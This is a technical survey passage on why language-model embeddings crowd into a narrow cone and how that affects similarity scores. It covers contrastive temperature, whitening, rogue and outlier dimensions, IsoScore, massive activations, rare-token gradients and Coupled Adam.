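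A low temperature in the contrastive loss can separate a text from the closest wrong texts without doing much to the typical random pair, although two papers link temperature to the spread of the whole collection. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) concludes that temperature controls both how far neighboring embeddings separate and how evenly the whole collection spreads. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) associates a lower temperature with more even spread, because each wrong text's share of the push is proportional to exp(cos/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a text with a cosine of 0.8 gets about 22,000 times as much of the push as one with a cosine of 0.7. At 0.05 the ratio is 7.4, and at 1 it is 1.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates the push on the closest wrong texts, and the total push shrinks as the match's cosine rises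 above theirs.

Very high temperatures fail for a different reason. With τ = 1 and a batch of 64, even a perfect match gets a probability of only 4% when the other texts' vectors are perpendicular to it, so the loss is nearly the same for a good encoder as for a mediocre one. Gao, Yao and Chen's model scored 85.4 on the STS-B development set at τ = 0.01, 86.2 at 0.05 and 64.0 at 1. The first two scores are nearly equal, although the loss can stay low with a much higher baseline at 0.01 than at 0.05.

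The type of training data also matters. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) measured the cosine between random words in versions of the language model Llama. Unsupervised contrastive training lowered the cosine, and supervised contrastive training raised it. The study measured token embeddings, but contrastive training acts on the embedding of the whole text, so the spread of the text embeddings may have changed differently.

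### What else the repairs changed

All these repairs reduced the crowding and raised the similarity scores, which suggested that the cone caused BERT's failure. However, Gao, Yao and Chen's own results show that the scores do not consistently rise as crowding falls. The table gives average scores on the seven similarity tests and, where available, average classifier accuracy on the seven classification tasks. The flow and whitening rows use the versions fitted to the entailment sentences.

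| Sentence embedding | Labeled pairs in training | Similarity | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | no | 61.3 | 81.5 |
| BERT, last layer averaged | no | 54.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-flow | no | 66.6 | – |
| BERT with whitening | no | 66.3 | – |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | no | 76.3 | 85.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | yes | 74.9 | 87.4 |
| SimCSE, supervised | yes | 81.6 | 86.5 |

BERT-flow and whitening flattened the spectrum more than SimCSE did, yet they scored about ten points lower on similarity. If the uneven spectrum were the main fault, they should have scored higher. Gao, Yao and Chen attribute the difference to alignment, since both methods spread out all the embeddings, including those of sentences with the same meaning, while SimCSE kept matching sentences together. BERT-flow and whitening also lowered accuracy on the classification tasks.

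An experiment with dropout indicates more clearly that spreading embeddings out is not enough to make them good. Gao, Yao and Chen repeated the unsupervised training with the same dropout pattern in both passes. The two embeddings of a sentence were then identical, so training could not pull them closer together and only pushed different sentences apart. Uniformity improved greatly, as it did in normal training, but alignment got worse. The score on the STS-B development set was 43.6, compared with 82.5 for normal training.

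*PromptBERT* (2022) questioned whether the cone was to blame for poor sentence embeddings. It compared averaging the vectors that enter the model's first layer, which do not yet depend on context, with averaging those that leave the last. In both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, the last-layer averages gave significantly worse similarity scores, and this loss appeared unrelated to the random-pair cosine of the sentences. The paper instead attributes the poor scores to biases in the token vectors, including one due to word frequency. A comparison of so few models can't rule out an effect of anisotropy, but it shows that a lower random-pair cosine need not bring a better score.

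There is also some evidence that the crowding did harm. Each yearly similarity test combines sets of sentence pairs from different sources, and Gao, Yao and Chen noticed that papers combined the scores differently. Some computed a correlation within each set and averaged the results, while others ranked all the pairs together. On the 2012 test, averaged BERT vectors scored 57.9 by the first method and 39.7 by the second. Differences between implementations explain some of this gap, since the two implementations also differ by five points on STS-B, which is scored as a single set. Most of the rest probably arises because baseline similarity varies with the type of text, so an unrelated pair from one source can score higher than a related pair from another. BERT-flow, fitted to the entailment sentences, scored 59.5 and 58.4, so it removed most of the gap but barely improved the ranking within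 each set.

Isotropy alone did not fix the problem, though. Whitening fitted to the test sentences makes them isotropic by construction. With it, Gao, Yao and Chen got 63.4 within sets on the same 2012 test, but only 42.9 with all pairs ranked together. Whitening fitted to the entailment sentences gave 61.4 and 57.8, respectively.

### Clustering, classification and fine-tuning

Embeddings are also used for clustering, in which an algorithm sorts documents into groups without seeing their labels. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) clustered five collections of 2,225 to 12,000 documents, each with 3 to 14 true groups. They embedded the documents with BERT and RoBERTa, using either the last layer or the average of all layers, and either left the vectors alone or reduced them to ten dimensions in one of three ways. For each of the 80 resulting combinations, they compared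 the groups found with the true ones and measured isotropy, for instance as one minus the random-pair cosine.

Across the 80 combinations, the correlations between isotropy and cluster quality lay between −0.15 and 0.07, and none were significant. Whitening gave the most isotropic vectors and improved the clusters. UMAP, which preserves each document's nearest neighbors, improved them more, although it usually increased the crowding. Averaging all the layers also made the vectors more crowded and the clusters better.

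Part of this result follows from the method. The k-means algorithm groups points by their distance from one another, so adding the same vector to every embedding changes the random-pair cosine without affecting the clusters. Ait-Saada and Nadif anticipated this objection and also ran k-means based on cosines, which gave similarly weak correlations. But pooling all 80 combinations mixes easy collections with hard ones, and the differences between them could hide a modest effect of isotropy within each. The study does show that crowded embeddings can cluster very well.

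In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) go further and argue that isotropy and clusters are incompatible. Good clusters require small distances within each group and large distances between groups. They derive that isotropy requires large distances between all points, including those in the same group. They add that a linear classifier also works best when all points with the same label collapse into a single point, so training a classifier should make embeddings less isotropic.

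The derivation has a gap. Doubling every distance leaves IsoScore, the measure they use, unchanged, so a high score does not require large distances. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane have equal variance in both directions, so the points are perfectly isotropic even though they are clustered.

The conflict is still real when there are few groups and many dimensions. If K groups shrink to K points, all the variance lies in at most K − 1 dimensions. Two points lie on a line, which gives an IsoScore of 0. With 14 groups in 768 dimensions, the score can be at most (13 − 1)/(768 − 1), or about 0.016. The practical conclusion therefore holds for most classification tasks, which have far fewer labels than an embedding has dimensions.

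Mickus and Attieh's experiments are consistent with this. They took existing sentence or word embeddings and adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, to suit a linear classifier over 1,000 steps. The four tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, recognizing entailment, identifying parts of speech, and assigning words to broad categories of meaning. On every task the clusters became tighter and IsoScore fell, with correlations between the two of −0.81 to −0.98. Because the vectors could move freely and there were no held-out examples, the results show what the training objective favors, but not whether less isotropic embeddings work better on new texts.

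*Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, by Rudman and Eickhoff, tested how isotropy affects performance when a language model is fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term to the training loss that rewards either more or less isotropy, depending on the sign of its weight. IsoScore, the measure of isotropy, is unreliable for small batches because a batch with fewer tokens than dimensions cannot vary in every direction. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore blend each batch's covariance with that of 250,000 token embeddings from the training data, and they compute the score over the token embeddings of all layers together. Across three language models and nine tasks, reducing isotropy usually improved performance, and increasing it nearly always worsened it.

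Rudman and Eickhoff also tried an older penalty that lowers the average cosine between token embeddings. It moved the average vector but had no effect on isotropy in their sense. Earlier claims about isotropy were therefore often about the position of the cloud of embeddings, which I-STAR does not target. For the same reason, they argue that any improvement in similarity scores from subtracting the average is probably unrelated to isotropy. Their experiments show that an elongated cloud can help, but leave open whether a narrow cone does.

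The results on fine-tuning and on similarity can both be right, because the two tasks use embeddings differently. A fine-tuned model has an output layer that learns which directions matter, so it loses nothing when a few directions hold most of the variance, provided they are the relevant ones. Cosine similarity weights every direction by its size, whether or not it is relevant. Mickus and Attieh also suggest that graded rankings suffer when embeddings form clusters, because the cosine jumps at the edge of each cluster, though they say they have no full theoretical explanation. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes from these studies that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task.

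## A few coordinates turn out to drive the similarity scores, 2021 to 2022

Cosine similarity weights coordinates by their size, so one very large coordinate can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that this happens in the transformers BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, and called such coordinates rogue dimensions.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

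A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine of two vectors u and v splits into one contribution per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d, with cᵢ = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The vectors u = (10, 1, 2) and v = (10, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.95, to which their three coordinates contribute 0.95, 0.02 and −0.02. Without the first coordinate, the vectors would be perpendicular.

Timkey and van Schijndel ran Wikipedia text through the models and averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of token embeddings. These averages add up to the average cosine similarity of the pairs, so they show each coordinate's share. An even split among the 768 coordinates in each transformer's embeddings would give each coordinate 0.13%.

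| Model and layer | Random-pair cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 (last) | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
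| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 averages 180. The other 767 average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so together they form a vector of length about 21. If coordinate 667 were always 180, the toy formula a²/(a² + b²) would give a typical pair a cosine of about 0.99. The measured average is 0.884, so the coordinate must be much smaller, or even negative, for some tokens.

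The split by coordinate shows that in these layers the shared direction lies almost exactly along a few axes, which makes it easy to find and correct. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of a few coordinates and not a global property of the space. The split alone cannot establish this, because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, but it could spread a value of 180 in one coordinate into about 6.5 in each of 768. The cone would then be just as narrow, with no rogue dimension to remove.

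In GPT-2's input layer, by contrast, the largest coordinate contributes only 5.4% of the random-pair cosine of 0.484. Timkey and van Schijndel report that after they removed the top five coordinates, the random-pair cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Their own figures make this doubtful for GPT-2's input layer, where the top five contribute at most 26% of the cosine, so about 0.36 should remain.

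### A raised average and distorted differences

A coordinate that is large but nearly the same for every token raises the cosine similarity of every pair. A large coordinate that varies a lot between tokens also affects which pairs score higher than others, which is more harmful because it can change the order of search results.

To test how much a single coordinate affects similarity scores, Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines of the same token pairs without the coordinate that contributed most. They then squared the correlation between the new and original cosines, which gives the share of the original variance that the remaining coordinates explain. That share was 99.8% for Word2vec, 82% for GPT-2's last layer and 57% for RoBERTa's, but only 4.6% for BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% for XLNet's layer 12. In those two layers, a single coordinate largely determined which tokens counted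 as similar.

GPT-2 needed more than one removal, and its figure fell to 23% without the top three coordinates. (The published figures for three and for five removed coordinates are identical in every layer of all four transformers, so one set is probably a misprint.)

A coordinate with a large average can distort cosines without varying much. Cosine multiplies the two vectors' values, so a small change in one gets multiplied by the large value of the other. Cosine also divides by the vectors' lengths, so even a constant coordinate contributes more to the cosine of two short vectors than to that of two long ones. Euclidean (straight-line) distance subtracts the values instead, so a constant part cancels.

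In BERT's last layer, one coordinate dominated cosine similarity, but none dominated Euclidean distance. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributor to the cosines, the remaining cosines explained only 21% of the original variance. When they repeated the test with Euclidean distance, removing the coordinate with the highest variance, the remaining distances still explained 99%.

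### Large coordinates with little influence on predictions

If a few coordinates dominate similarity, the model might also rely on them most. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

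The rogue dimensions dominated cosine similarity but not the models' predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them barely changed the model's output. The gap between their effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Still, zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

One possible reason is how a language model uses its last layer. The model scores each word in the vocabulary by a dot product with the token embedding, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. A coordinate that adds about the same amount to every word's score has almost no effect on the probabilities, however large it is, but it still affects cosine similarity.

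The rogue dimensions often took distinctive values for the first token of the input and for the full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of different inputs had a mean cosine above 0.99 with each other, whatever the words were. Tokens in other positions had mean cosines of 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Two tokens can therefore have a high cosine simply because both came first in their inputs.

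### Standardization

The simplest correction that Timkey and van Schijndel tried is standardization. It subtracts each coordinate's average μᵢ over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardization gives every coordinate an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so none can dominate by size. Unlike whitening, it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place. Li and colleagues had already tried standardization on BERT's sentence vectors.

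Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections on 4,577 word pairs from four collections of human similarity ratings. They averaged each word's token embeddings over 200 to 500 sentences, then measured the rank correlation between the pairs' cosine similarities and the human ratings at each layer.

Standardization worked best, improving the correlation in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centering alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary so much that they still dominate after centering. Mu and Viswanath's All-but-the-Top, with seven principal components removed, generally worked but left the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with poor correlations. In RoBERTa, removing one component worked better. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components gave no significant improvement, however many were removed.

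Earlier studies had found that similarity scores from the last layers agreed poorly with human judgments, and some concluded that those layers had become specialized for the training task. After standardization, scores from the later layers agreed with human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. The later layers therefore still contained information about word meaning that was not visible in the raw cosines. The test covers only part of what a layer encodes, though, because averaging a word over hundreds of sentences removes most of the effect of context.

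Rogue dimensions do not always prevent useful comparisons. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, found them in XLSR-53, a transformer trained on recordings in 53 languages. In layers 1 to 23, the coordinate with the highest average was about 3 to 10 times as large as the next. The researchers nevertheless used uncorrected cosines to search 1,000 Spanish recordings for a spoken word that occurred in ten of them. With the best layer, 55% of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 17% for standard acoustic features. (The ten included the recording that supplied the query, so one hit was easy.)

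### The 2019 analysis without five coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel also reran Ethayarajh's analysis of context after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the similarity scores in each layer. With all coordinates included, two occurrences of the same word in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet seemed no more alike than two random words. After the removal, occurrences of the same word were highly similar in every layer of every model, and the similarity between words in the same sentence rose steadily from layer to layer.

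Removing the coordinates that contribute most to the random-pair cosine was bound to lower it, but the cosines between occurrences of the same word could have fallen too. They stayed high, which is good evidence that GPT-2's last layer still encodes which word it is processing. The result also fits the cap on baseline-adjusted scores, since subtracting a baseline of 0.99 leaves a score of at most 0.01, while subtracting 0.25 leaves at most 0.75.

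### Clusters inside the cone

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argued that parts of the crowded space are isotropic. It identified isolated clusters of token embeddings and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. According to Timkey and van Schijndel, this work reduced the space to three dimensions with principal component analysis and found clusters that were isotropic within.

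On this view, a model can have a high average cosine without wasting its embedding space. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues took the result to suggest that transformers can already use the space's full expressive capacity. If so, a global correction would add little.

The evidence for local isotropy depends on the measure used, because a cluster can have a low mean cosine after centering without being spread equally in all directions.

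*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) grouped token embeddings into clusters, then found and removed the dominant directions in each cluster separately. Token embeddings tend to cluster by word type, kind of entity or word sense, and the dominant directions may differ between clusters. Removing them cluster by cluster made the space more isotropic than removing dominant directions from the whole space, even with fewer directions removed.

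### How IsoScore works

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to measure the shape of a cloud of vectors without regard to its location. For a cloud in n dimensions, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Rotate the cloud onto its principal components and list the variances λ₁, …, λₙ along them.
2. Rescale this list, treated as a vector, to length √n. A list of n ones has the same length.
3. Compute the distance between the rescaled list and the list of ones, and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(n − √n)). The result, δ, is 0 for a perfectly even spread and 1 for a line.
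4. Convert δ to an effective number of dimensions, k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n.
5. Rescale to the range from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1).

Steps 2 to 4 simplify to a short formula:

k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

In a plane with variances of 3 and 1, k is 16/10, or 1.6, so the IsoScore is 0.6. With variances of 75 and 1, k is 1.03 and the IsoScore is 0.03.

The average vector appears nowhere in the formula. Rudman and colleagues tested this on a round cloud in 10 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, by adding the same number to every coordinate. The calculated values below show why the random-pair cosine fails such a test:

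| Added to every coordinate | Random-pair cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | about 0.9 | 1 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 1 |

The cloud keeps exactly the same shape throughout. It only moves away from the origin, so its points lie in an ever narrower cone.

Token embeddings from every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an IsoScore below 0.18. The scores did not fall significantly from early to late layers, although average cosines had suggested that later layers were more anisotropic. Rudman and colleagues also argue that the embeddings of such models do not necessarily occupy a narrow cone. They are right about what the scores show, because a low IsoScore neither implies a cone nor rules one out. But they also report that one coordinate of GPT-2's average vector was 198, which suggests a large offset from the origin.

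A rogue dimension with high variance lowers IsoScore. If one coordinate holds a share s of the total variance, the number of effective dimensions, k, can be at most 1/s². Parupudi measured a share of 41% in GPT-2's sentence embeddings, so they have fewer than 6 effective dimensions out of 768. A rogue dimension that is large but constant doesn't affect IsoScore, even if it brings every cosine close to 1.

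IsoScore also measures the whole cloud rather than its parts, so it can be low even if Cai and colleagues are right that the individual clusters are isotropic. For example, two clusters in 768 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, each have an IsoScore of 1. If their centers lie 40 units apart, the combined cloud has a variance of 401 along the line between the centers and 1 in every other direction, which gives an IsoScore of about 0.01.

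### Outlier dimensions that favor common words

In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) later found that some very large coordinates do matter to a language model's predictions. They studied the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median size, over 50,000 passages, was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand coordinates.

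In the model Pythia-12B, setting all 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing 36 random coordinates instead changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Without the outlier dimensions, the model also predicted a wider variety of tokens, about 11,100 instead of 7,500. With only the outlier dimensions left, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages.

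These coordinates work like a constant term that raises the scores of common words. Even in passages where Pythia-12B correctly predicted "States", they added strongly to the score for "the", and the other 5,084 coordinates had to outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues found this effect in five of the eight models. In two others, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

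The result for Pythia differs from what Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2 and XLNet, but so do the tests. Macocco and colleagues selected outlier dimensions by size and zeroed them all together, whereas the 2021 study selected coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity and zeroed them one at a time. Together, the studies suggest that the role of a large coordinate depends on the model, so its share of the cosine is a poor guide to its importance.

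### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions in the last layer are large for most tokens. Massive activations, by contrast, are values about 1,000 times the average that appear in a few coordinates of a few tokens, mostly in the middle layers. These tokens are usually the first in the input or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Timkey and van Schijndel found distinctive values in similar tokens.

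*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen language models. One or two early blocks add a huge value to certain coordinates. Later blocks add their outputs to the same vector, so the value persists until blocks near the end add an equally large value of opposite sign.

In Llama 2 7B, the early block is a feed-forward network that acts as an amplifier. For an affected coordinate, its output is roughly

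λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalized vector, s is a trigger direction and λ is a large constant. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they rise together in nearly fixed proportions. The affected tokens therefore end up with almost parallel vectors, and their cosines approach 1 even if they were different before.

In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues found that this map moves the token towards the trigger direction. RoBERTa's first tokens are also nearly parallel, but this explanation cannot apply to them because they draw on the whole input.

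*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations emerge within a single layer and that the resulting vectors then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes part of the amplifier account. The formula above assumes that the network's activation function, SiLU, leaves the affected tokens' values almost unchanged, but the paper finds that this holds in only a few models. It reports instead that a single input coordinate controls whether massive activations appear.

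For text embeddings, massive activations matter most when someone averages token embeddings from a middle layer. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, one value 1,000 times the typical size makes a vector about 16 times as long as usual. Suppose that the first token of every text has such a vector, always in the same direction, and that all other token vectors are perpendicular to it and to one another. The cosine between the averages of two texts would then be 0.97 for texts of 10 tokens, 0.72 for 100 tokens and 0.20 for 1,000. In this simple case the crowding weakens as texts get longer, so a massive first token cannot by itself explain why long texts crowd most.

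Researchers disagree about what massive activations are for. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Mingjie Sun and others. Setting these activations to zero badly damaged a model, but fixing them at their average had almost no effect, so they evidently served as constants.

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that the large values also protect a network against small changes to its input. They found such values outside transformers too, for example in the image classifier ResNet18. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations lowered accuracy from 63% to 26%. The share of predictions that survived a small, deliberately harmful change to the input fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations barely affected either figure. But the experiment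 is weak evidence that the large values specifically protect the network, because a model that has lost more than half its accuracy may be fragile for many reasons.

Zeroing a value in a trained model shows that the model depends on it, but not that a model trained without it would be worse. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of training without extreme values by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.1 (lower is better). An extra normalization step after each block cut the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Adding a gate to the attention output, controlled by the token's current vector, cut it to 202, with a perplexity of 10.0. Language models can therefore predict text just as well without extreme values, but these experiments did not test whether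 such models are equally robust or produce better text embeddings.

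## Explanations from training and from attention, 2019 to 2026

Rogue dimensions account for much of a model's crowding, but they don't explain its cause. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training loss, the optimizer, self-attention and the way gradients follow the data. They disagree partly because they measured different vectors. A language model's embedding table holds one fixed vector, or row, for each token in its vocabulary. Its hidden states are the token embeddings that its layers compute afresh for every text. The main studies of causes did not measure text embeddings, which come from pooling hidden states.

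### Rare tokens and the training loss

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found a cone in the embedding table of a transformer that translates English into German. The cosine between two rows was positive in almost every case. A recurrent translation model gave similar results, so a cone in the table does not require a transformer. (They contrast this with word2vec, whose vectors looked widely spread in a two-dimensional plot, although Mimno and Thompson had found a cone in skip-gram.)

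These models use weight tying, which means that the same table serves as the input to the first layer and as the weights of the output layer. At the output, the model compares its last hidden state h with every row w and gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(h · wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · wⱼ)

If the true next token is t, the loss is −log pₜ, which equals −h · wₜ + log Σⱼ exp(h · wⱼ). Differentiating with respect to each row gives the gradients:

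- (pₜ − 1)h for the row of the true token
- pᵢh for every other row

A gradient descent step moves the true token's row towards h in proportion to 1 − pₜ, and every other row directly away from h in proportion to the probability of that row's token.

Suppose a token makes up a millionth of the text and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Over a million positions, its row gets one pull and 999,999 pushes. An untrained model gives every token a probability of about 1/50,000, so the pushes add up to about 20 times the pull. Other rare tokens get nearly the same pushes from the same hidden states, so their rows move together. In the translation data, more than 90% of the vocabulary is rare, with each token making up less than a thousandth of the text.

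The pushes accumulate only if the hidden states are unevenly spread, since otherwise they would cancel. Gao and colleagues consider the extreme case of a token that never occurs. Moving its row in any direction that has a negative dot product with every hidden state keeps lowering the loss, so the row can grow without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin.

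Layer normalization, they argue, practically guarantees this. It first rescales a vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain gₖ and adds a learned bias bₖ. Because the rescaled coordinates sum to 0, every hidden state satisfies

h₁/g₁ + … + h_d/g_d = b₁/g₁ + … + b_d/g_d

The right-hand side is the same for every text and is almost never exactly 0. All hidden states therefore lie on a plane that does not pass through the origin, and unused rows can move away along the direction perpendicular to it. The plane may pass very close to the origin, though, in which case the hidden states can still point almost anywhere.

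As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between rows to the loss. On English to German, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.3 to 28.4. But the penalty lowers the cosines regardless of what raised them, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, that the rows can still degenerate under certain conditions even with the penalty.

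### Freezing the rare rows

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by intervening in training. They trained a 6-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and divided its vocabulary into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. The embeddings of the rare tokens crowded together first, and the others followed. They then trained the model again with the rare tokens' embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

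To measure isotropy, they used

I = min Z(a) / max Z(a), with Z(a) = Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · a)

where a runs over the principal directions of the table, computed around the origin. A value near 1 means that no direction stands out. Freezing the rare rows raised I for the whole table from 0.293 to 0.739. The rise among the rare rows themselves means little, since random vectors that never move stay evenly spread. The frequent rows provide the real evidence, because they trained normally and still rose from 0.426 to 0.840. When Yu and colleagues froze the rare rows only for the first part of training, isotropy fell steeply among the rare rows as soon as they began to move, and then among the frequent ones.

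Freezing the embeddings of rare tokens is not a usable fix, because it raised perplexity on those tokens from 814 to 3,018. Overall perplexity hardly changed, since rare tokens make up so little of the text. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for the harmful part of the gradient. Removing the pushes that rare embeddings receive in contexts where another rare token comes next left the isotropy score I at only 0.317. The harmful pushes came from contexts where a common token comes next. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with these pushes as without them.

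Their method, adaptive gradient gating, weakens those pushes more for tokens that have appeared less often recently. In a 24-layer model, the isotropy score I rose from 0.377 to 0.813 and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. Cosines between rows also agreed better with human ratings of word similarity, with the rank correlation on one test rising from 0.34 to 0.55.

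This is strong evidence that pushes on rare tokens help produce the cone in the embedding table. The study did not measure hidden states, so this evidence does not cover them, and it leaves a question about the loss itself unanswered.

### How the optimizer moves the average

The puzzle is that the pushes and the pull cancel exactly. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, add up the gradients of all the rows at one position:

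(pₜ − 1)h + Σ pᵢh (over all i ≠ t) = (Σᵢ pᵢ − 1)h = 0

The probabilities sum to 1, so the rows' gradients sum to zero. Under stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, each row moves by the same multiple of its gradient, so the average of the rows never changes. In the earlier example, rare rows move away from the typical hidden state and common rows move towards it by the same total amount. Skip-gram lacks this balance because its pushes at first outweigh its pull.

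Nearly all language models train with Adam instead. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. This enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually small. A row's gradient is large mainly when its token is the right answer, so v should be roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Measurements during training support this, with linear fits explaining 85% of the variance on average. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore has its steps scaled up about 100 times more. The steps no longer cancel, and the average row drifts in the direction that rare tokens are pushed.

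Coupled Adam replaces each row's v with the average of v over the whole vocabulary. All rows then get the same scaling, which restores the cancellation. The rest of the model trains with ordinary Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared the two on models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In the table, offset is the length of the mean row divided by the mean length of the rows, and word similarity is the correlation with human ratings. Each cell lists ordinary Adam first and Coupled Adam second.

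| Parameters | Training tokens | Offset | Word similarity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.57 | 3.03, 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.58 | 2.68, 2.65 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40, 0.06 | 0.55, 0.66 | 2.257, 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41, 0.14 | 0.54, 0.67 | 2.131, 2.129 |

For rows of similar length, an offset of 0.82 corresponds to a random-pair cosine of about 0.67. Training only the table with stochastic gradient descent also kept the offset at 0.02 or less, as the derivation predicts. Together, the two interventions are convincing evidence that Adam's unequal scaling causes most of the table's offset.

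Coupled Adam's benefit to the language model is less clear. The gain in loss at 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens is tiny and comes from one run of each method, and with less data Coupled Adam was slightly worse. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the remaining offset of 0.14, because their derivation covers only the gradients from the output layer. A tied table also gets gradients from its use as the input, and these need not sum to zero.

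A fixed average does not strictly rule out a cone either. A few long rows pointing one way can balance many short rows pointing the other way, and because cosine ignores length, the short rows still form a cone. Coupled Adam does make the rows of common tokens longer than those of rare ones, whereas ordinary Adam makes them shorter. Still, the large gains in word similarity suggest that the cosines improved a great deal.

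One of their side experiments also casts doubt on I, the isotropy measure that both studies use. When they raised the learning rate of the coupled table in steps, I fell from 0.97 to 0.01, but the offset rose only from 0.01 to 0.06 and word similarity stayed between 0.55 and 0.58. Because I depends on exponentials of dot products, it falls when the rows get longer, even if every cosine stays the same.

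### From the table to the hidden states

An offset in the table does not automatically produce one in the hidden states, because at the output it has no effect on them. Adding the same vector c to every row multiplies every exp(h · wᵢ) by exp(h · c), and this factor cancels when the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vector also cancels in the gradient for the hidden state, Σ pᵢwᵢ − wₜ.

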